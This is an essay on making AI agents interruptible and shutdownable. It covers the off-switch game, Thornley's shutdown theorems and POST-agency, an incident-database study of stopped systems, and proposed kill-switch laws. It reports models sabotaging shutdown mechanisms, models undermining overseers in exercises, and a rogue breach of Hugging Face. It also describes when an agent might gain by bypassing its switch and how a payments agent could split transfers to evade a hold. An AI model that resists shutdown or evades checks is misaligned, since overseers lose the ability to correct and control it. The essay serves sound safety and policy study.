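A joint-action learner observes what every agent did and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners meet both conditions if they use a neutral rule and explore enough. Interruptions change how often each combination occurs, but not what follows from it. The drawback is that the number of values grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with ten possible actions each have 1,000 combinations in every state, and twenty agents have 10<sup>20</sup>.

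Independent learners avoid this drawback by recording only their own actions, but then they can't tell a partner's choice from an interruption. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 if the agent's partner also chooses A and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 6. The partner chooses A 90% of the time, so the average reward for A is 9. Then an operator begins forcing the partner to choose B in half the rounds.

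| Rounds the agent learns from | How often the partner chooses A | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 90% | 9 | 6 | A |
| Half interrupted, all rounds kept | 45% | 4.5 | 6 | B |
| Half interrupted, those rounds discarded | 90% | 9 | 6 | A |

The agent switches to B once interruptions affect more than a third of the rounds. If its partner has the same payoffs and learns in the same way, the partner will soon learn that choosing A rarely gives it a good payoff, and switch too. Both may then stay with B after the interruptions end, although they would get higher payoffs if both chose A. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a similar game to prove that independent Q-learners fail the second condition, even though Q-learning is neutral.

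A joint-action learner would record 10 for "both choose A" and 0 for "I choose A, partner chooses B", and the interruptions would not change either entry. The interruptions could still influence its choices if it also predicted how often its partner would choose A. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that the second condition would then have to cover those predictions too.

### Discarding interrupted rounds

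The last row of the table illustrates their pruning theorem. Independent learners meet both conditions if they use a neutral rule, explore enough, and discard every round in which an operator interrupted any agent. To know which rounds to discard, each agent needs a signal after every round showing whether an operator interrupted any agent in the group. A signal about only the agent's own interruptions would not help in the example, because the operator interrupted only its partner.

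The harness could supply this signal to the firm's own three agents, but the mill's agent wouldn't report its halts to the bookkeeping service. Pruning also discards much of the data when the group is large. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of being interrupted in any round, a group of 20 keeps 36% of its rounds, while a group of 200 keeps about one in 28,500.

Discarding interrupted rounds can also distort an agent's estimates if the interruptions depend on the outcome. Suppose the operator stepped in only after seeing that A was about to yield no reward. Discarding those rounds would leave only successes, and A would seem to be worth 10 instead of 9. El Mhamdi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an interruption doesn't depend on the round's outcome. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce a bias.

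While interruptions continue, an agent that ignores them and keeps choosing A earns 4.5 per round, when it could earn 6 from B. Designers who want safe interruptibility accept this loss so that the agent will behave correctly once the interruptions stop.

### The off-switch game

The theory of safely interruptible agents assumes that their rewards are already correct, so the agents learn nothing from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that is trying to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot therefore treats a stop as evidence that its plan was bad.

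The robot has an action in mind that is worth *U* to her, and *U* may be negative. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. If she knows *U* and decides rationally, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

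The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting at once and switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, and it is better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the payments agent estimates that a transfer has an 80% chance of being genuine, worth 10 to the bakery, and a 20% chance of being fraudulent, worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for an owner who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she would stop the transfer if it were fraudulent.

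If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. This table adds a second agent that is 99% sure the transfer is genuine.

| Owner's error rate | Waiting, for the 80% sure agent (acting is worth 4) | Waiting, for the 99% sure agent (acting is worth 9.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.9 |

The less certain agent does better by waiting if the owner is wrong less than a third of the time. The more certain agent does better by waiting only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If its confidence is justified, bypassing an owner who is wrong more often than that is better on average. But a convincing forged invoice could make an agent just as confident.

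Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for an agent whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and *C* is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is larger when the agent is less certain and when the person responds more strongly to the merits of the action. The second is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a case where waiting is wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

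*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, under several models of limited human rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But making an agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Robots that were too uncertain couldn't pick a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of options.

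*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines private information, which can make even a sensible person look unreliable. The owner may stop a good payment if the payments agent has read a genuine confirmation from the mill that she hasn't seen. Showing her the confirmation with the request would be better than bypassing her. The original off-switch game also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, a robot might have reason to disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

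### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that aren't trying to benefit anyone. He asks how to design such an agent so that it shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why this is hard.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that an agent able to distinguish outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, a patient agent will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the sacrifices it will accept. The theorems assume conditions that sound harmless,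 for example that adding another option doesn't reverse the agent's preference between two others.

Making the agent exactly indifferent to shutdown is not a stable solution. If it values a short run and a long run equally, any small improvement to the long run, such as paying one more bill, gives it a reason to resist. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes a lack of preference that no such improvement can remove. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. The agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

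With some further conditions, POST leads the agent to maximise its expected results while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of shutdown at each moment. Suppose the payments agent can spend some of its time preventing a shutdown at noon.

| Action | Bills paid if it stops at noon | Bills paid if it runs all day | Chance of running all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 50% |
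| Prevent the shutdown | 4 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary agent that maximises the number of bills would expect 7.5 bills from leaving the button alone and 8.5 from preventing the shutdown, so it would resist. A POST agent compares 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone. The example depends on resistance reducing the number of bills. Otherwise the two rows would be the same, and the POST agent would have no reason to avoid resisting.

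The proposal doesn't require the agent to have good goals. Thornley applies it to an agent that cares only about making paperclips, and calls the proposal a third line of defence in case developers fail to give agents the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Critics might object that an agent with such gaps in its preferences would accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and would fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

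To train such agents, developers lower the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time before shutdown, and keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose the length at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on language models as well as simpler agents. In a new setting where the language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred, the average probability that they did so fell after training from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1% afterwards. This is early evidence that the method can affect language models, but a model that still gives something up to influence its shutdown almost a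 third of the time is far from reliable.

### Thorstad's replies

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request may likewise change what an agent expects from carrying on, because the request is a sign that something is wrong. If the agent also cares about human preferences, it won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying the request, and Thornley's theorem needs an indifference of this kind.

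The first part of this reply has the same weakness as the off-switch game, because a request changes an agent's expectations only as far as the agent trusts the person's judgement. The second part assumes that the agent cares about human preferences. Thorstad replies that an agent would resist an emphatic warning of catastrophe only if it were far more indifferent to people than ordinary imperfect training would make it. That is plausible for catastrophes, which are his subject. But the bookkeeping firm also needs its agents to accept a routine halt for maintenance, and such a halt gives them no evidence that their payments are harmful.

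Thorstad's other objection is that choosing the length of its life at random can hurt an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can choose between a short life, in which it can collect one coin, and a longer one, in which it can collect 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, but one that chooses at random averages 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer life can contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. As Thorstad notes, they acknowledge that the score differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

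How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agents run. If the firm renews the agents' leases, as it should for security anyway, a payments agent loses little by ignoring its own survival. The same neutrality could seriously handicap a robot that has to recharge its battery to finish a job.

Thorstad also criticises theorems that try to establish how common shutdown avoidance would be. One, by Krakovna and Kramár, treats every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely, which implies that training has no influence on behaviour in new situations. But learning can carry over to new situations. For example, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that how an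 agent would behave under most variations of its goals is a poor guide to how it will actually behave.

### Why the results do not carry over to language models

Researchers have found that some recent language models interfere with attempts to shut them down, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to predict what future models would do when the stakes are catastrophic. None of the theorems establishes how often the bookkeeping firm's agents would interfere with a shutdown, because language-model agents either don't meet the theorems' assumptions or haven't been shown to meet them.

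The results on safe interruptibility concern agents that keep a table of values and return to the same states repeatedly. A language model's state includes all the text in its context, so the same state may never occur twice. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work, and warn that a network may learn too much from the states that interruptions push it into. Reinforcement learning for language models also usually relies on policy-search methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible.

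The off-switch game assumes an agent that maximises a person's benefit and has a well-founded estimate of its own uncertainty. Developers can't set that uncertainty in a language model as they would set σ in the formula, and instructing the model to be unsure only adds text to its input. Thornley's theorems are more general, because they require only that an agent behave as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. But a language model may choose differently when someone rewords the question, so developers would have to test whether its choices are consistent enough for the theorems to apply.

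A deployed model usually has fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a halt during service doesn't train it. But the agent can still learn from the halt by saving notes to persistent memory. Suppose the gate holds a transfer of 4,500 euros, and the payments agent saves the note "Transfers above 1,000 euros get held, but smaller ones go through". A later session that retrieves the note might split a payment into five parts. For such an agent, El Mhamdi and colleagues' second condition would have to cover what it writes to memory as well as changes to its weights.

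The firm would still want its agents to remember some stops. If the owner rejects a payment because the account is false, the agents should remember that, as the off-switch game suggests, but they should learn nothing about payments from a maintenance halt. The harness should therefore record the reason for each stop and prevent the agents' memory from storing rules about what the gate allows.

The reason for a halt also matters if the firm later trains a model on its logs. Discarding all halted sessions would resemble the procedure in the pruning theorem, but the theorem assumes that interruptions don't depend on outcomes, and people often halt a session because it is going wrong. The remaining logs would contain few of the forged invoices that someone caught, and a model trained on them could learn that unfamiliar account numbers are nearly always safe to pay.

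## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

A working stop mechanism can still go unused. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

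Deciding whether to stop an escalator is easy because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. The decision is harder when agents pay bills, because wrong payments look like correct ones, few people are allowed to halt the service, and a needless halt can delay someone's wages. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what the equipment can interrupt, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

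### Five parties who could stop the payments

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agents are again sending customers' money to the forger. At least five parties could do something about it.

| Party | What it may notice | What it can stop | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the employee on duty) | Held transfers, odd patterns in the log | Whatever the firm's rules allow | She may need a manager's permission |
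| Deploying company (the firm) | Bank records, customers' complaints | Its agents' credentials, tools and server | It can't halt the model itself or other firms' agents |
| Model provider | Requests and outputs from many customers | The model's answers, for one customer or all | It has no list of genuine suppliers |
| Infrastructure provider (the cloud company) | Traffic and computing load | The servers it rents out | It can't tell a fraudulent payment from ordinary work |
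| Regulator | Reports that firms send in | Whatever a law lets it order | It learns late and relies on others to act |

The mill may notice before any of them because it hasn't been paid, but it has no authority over the agents. Perez finds the same mismatch in law. Banks, hospitals and airlines often discover an AI failure before the model's provider does, but the EU's AI Act then requires them only to suspend their own use and notify others. It gives them no authority over whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

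It is also unclear who may order a stop when a company buys software with agents built in. IT Brew asks whether that should be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. CrowdStrike's kill switch gives the power to the customer's security team. The Indian Express reports that the company made the switch available on 3 November 2026. For the bookkeeping firm, the sensible arrangement is a written rule letting the employee on duty halt payments without first finding a manager.

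### Why people approve too much

Automation bias can lead people who supervise automatic systems to accept output that is wrong, and algorithm aversion can lead them to overrule output that is right. Their attention also fades when a process rarely needs action, as is normal for a working payment service. Perez draws these findings from research on human oversight, including Green's study of 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. Green concluded that such policies make the algorithms look legitimate by requiring a check that people can't perform.

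Much of that research concerns algorithms that recommend decisions, so the effect may differ in size for someone who approves an agent's payments. Some evidence comes from cases closer to agents. Perez reports on exercises in which models tried to undermine the people overseeing them. The models' success depended as much on the evaluators' lapses of attention and misplaced trust as on the models' skill. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the tests and had evidence of the agents' message board, but they let the tests continue.

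Simple arithmetic shows why careful people end up approving everything. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 payments a month, ten of them fraudulent, and its monitor flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the genuine ones. These rates are invented, and the 2% is optimistic.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 200 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts are real. An employee who approved every one without looking would be right about 96% of the time and would probably go weeks without learning of a mistake. Checking each alert with a five-minute call to the supplier would take her over 17 hours a month. The study of old agent logs that Shah and Kathrotia cite found a much higher false-alarm rate, 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the firm would get more than 2,900 alerts a month, and nobody would make the roughly 245 hours of calls needed to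 check them.

Blame can make this worse when an organisation places a person beside a machine to absorb responsibility but gives her no real control. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for such a person. The firm shouldn't treat the employee's click as proof that somebody checked the account number.

### Automatic halts and the cost of false alarms

A program can order a stop in time when a person can't. At the earlier rate of 40 actions a second, the agents start 4,800 more actions while an employee spends two minutes reading an alert. But a program applies its rule even where the rule makes no sense, so it may halt wage payments because the company hired an unusual number of people that month.

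Whether to halt depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of halting for nothing. Halting is better on average when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose holding a genuine payment for an hour costs the firm 2 euros, and letting a fraudulent one through would lose it 840. Holding a payment is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds 2/842, or about 0.2%. Halting the whole service might cost 6,000 euros in late wages and staff time if the alert is false, and prevent a loss of 30,000 if it is real. Halting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of fraud exceeds 6,000/36,000, or about 17%. An alert that is real one time in 23 (about 4%) justifies holding the payment but not stopping the service.

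The firm can let the gate hold single transfers automatically and leave the larger halt to a person, who has time to decide because the suspicious money isn't moving. If several alerts point to the same new account, fraud is more likely, and automatically halting all payments to that account may also be justified. The firm must also decide what happens when nobody answers. A supplier's payment should stay on hold, but if wages are due that afternoon, the gate should call a second person.

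Perez notes that it is sometimes safest for a machine to stop itself and only then call a person, and that some aircraft already have systems with the authority to overrule the crew. Giving a machine this authority can be dangerous, so an automatic safeguard needs good evidence just as a person does. In 2019 US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because its flight-control software had played a part in two fatal crashes.

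### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

Perez also examined how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version holds 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

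The models had to determine whether the AI was central to the harm, what had stopped it, and whether a stop had been feasible. When a stop was possible but did not happen, Perez also recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing. He removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. He resolved disagreements by a fixed procedure. He registered it after both models had finished and he had reviewed a preview of 200 cases, but before he applied it to the whole collection.

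In 972 incidents, about 80% of the total, the system was not stopped. Among the other 241, a company withdrew its own system in 76 cases, a government agency ordered the stop in 58, and a court ordered it in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34, and a kill switch built into the system stopped it in 32.

The 80% isn't the share of all malfunctioning systems that nobody stops, because there may be nothing to report if someone halts an agent before it does harm. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez counts it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. He doesn't count a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child, because that harm was already complete. The pedestrian's death was also complete, so the difference isn't obvious.

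### What was missing

Every incident was coded as possible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases that were not stopped, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, no stop was available, although one was possible. The table breaks down those 632 cases by type of harm and, separately, by how independently the system acted.

| Cases | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
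|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System did not act as an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acted as an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors for years, and courts could have stopped consulting it, but no institution had the job of suspending it. When a Tesla drove under a white lorry in 2016, the problem was missing technology rather than missing authority, because the equipment to recognise the danger in time did not yet exist.

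A payments agent that sends money to a forger causes economic harm and acts as an agent, so the two halves of the table support opposite conclusions about it. The data can't settle which applies. Only 6 of the 30 agents for which technology was missing were software agents (15 were vehicles and 8 were robots), which I think is too few to draw conclusions about bookkeeping.

The classifications are also uncertain. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases and on feasibility in 60%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

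$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced about 63% agreement. Chance agreement is high because most incidents had no stop. Kappa was only 0.32 for feasibility. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them, so two models can make the same mistake.

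The split between authority and technology is the weakest result, because no measure of agreement exists for it and it depends on a convention. Perez treated harm from deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law, although he acknowledges in his coding rules that reliably screening such content beforehand isn't technically feasible. Moving all 236 informational cases from the "authority" column to the technology column would reduce the overall share missing authority from 80% to 43%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the convention. The finding that most of the recorded harms continued without a stop is more robust, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise that share to about 86%.

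Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer and a chatbot that resisted its operators' first corrections. That proportion may rise, because the collection ends before the attack on Hugging Face and software agents are becoming more common.

### Seven of forty instruments

Perez then looked for binding stopping requirements in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. He found them in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. None of the seven requires a coordinated halt at several of the points where an agent can be stopped, or specifies who may approve a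 restart.

Thirteen of the forty are American state laws about companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. Counting them as one law changes the proportion to seven out of 28. Perez leaves out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials suspend automated systems. Neither point changes his main observation that few general AI laws deal with stopping AI systems.

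In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so theft alone would not qualify.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company deploying the system must ensure that someone oversees it.

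The duty doesn't yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, the rule probably wouldn't cover the bookkeeping service, because the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

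Where the article does apply, it doesn't specify what evidence should lead the overseer to press the button. Article 26(5) tells the deploying company to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, so the company decides whether to suspend its own use. No public authority may press the button, but national authorities can order a company to withdraw or disable a system. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are suited to removing a product from the market. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are measured in days, and a forger can empty an account in minutes, so a report may come too late to prevent the loss.

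### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law when Perez updated his survey on 4 October. IT Brew mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that also proposes an "emergency button".

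The House bill would require some AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability and would let the government order its use. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that would take more than $100 million of computing to develop, and applies only to companies that host them for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut it down.

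An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that a "covered incident" has happened. Examples include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or 100 million dollars of damage.
2. The secretary orders measures in proportion to the danger, which may start with limits on access.
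3. The company carries out the order. The government gets no switch of its own.
4. The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users where possible, and confirms that it has acted.
5. Officials may check this through audits and inspections.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order. The bill would apply to the bookkeeping firm's model provider but not to the firm. The damage threshold equals roughly 100,000 stolen flour payments, so the firm would still rely on its own stop for ordinary fraud.

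### California's executive order

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asks state agencies to report by 16 November on whether an AI kill switch is feasible, but doesn't impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). In the order, he also asks whether an independent organisation should continually verify that the switch works (La Nación, *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”*). Such verification would go further than Article 14, because it would keep a company from claiming a capability it had never tested.

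Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to growing public alarm and reports that the recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature. The state named its experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). In early November, The Indian Express reported that their study of emergency brakes was still to come.

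A 2025 California law, SB 53, already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Perez points out that the law doesn't specify what officials should do with a report or give them the power to interrupt the model.

### Arguments over mandatory shutdown

Supporters want the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", in Lieu's words (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Perez's better argument is that a halt may need several companies to act at once, and nobody can currently compel them to. The companies and internet registries that contained the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, formed a voluntary coalition, and any member could leave if it disliked a request. A legal duty would also make companies build shutdown mechanisms before an emergency, when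 there is time to test them.

One objection is that a switch may not work. Semafor notes that models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Another team, using realistic, harmless situations, found a shutdown-resistance rate of about 16%. A switch outside the model doesn't depend on the model's output, so it answers much of this objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of copies. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security compares a universal kill switch to shutting down the internet globally. The House bill doesn't attempt a universal switch. It covers only hosted services, which leaves out models that people run on their own computers.

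Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, tells Reason that companies might treat the legal requirement as enough and stop competing on safety. That could happen, but the same objection applies to almost any minimum standard. The lack of a requirement also hasn't led leading developers to commit to halting models already in operation. Perez found no such commitment in their safety policies.

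The concern that a stop would disrupt businesses that depend on the halted model is harder to dismiss. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises it. If the government suspended the bookkeeping firm's model over an incident at another company, the bakery's bills would go unpaid even though its own agents had done nothing wrong. The bill could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the technology, but this would help only if the bookkeeping firm had tested its agents with the substitute.

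Thierer also thinks the power is more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency. The June order against Anthropic's models gives that fear some support. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but published no specific national-security finding, while Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known. But the government used export controls to do this, without a kill-switch law, so refusing to pass one would leave the power in place without agreed triggers or a set procedure. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute.

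Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez proposes that an emergency order should name the activity to be stopped, limit the effect on other users, give reasons and expire soon unless officials show again that it is necessary. It should also say who decides when the system may restart, and the companies affected should get a prompt review. Those limits would reduce the harm from a mistaken order, but the official who signs it will still rely on evidence that comes mostly from the company being stopped.
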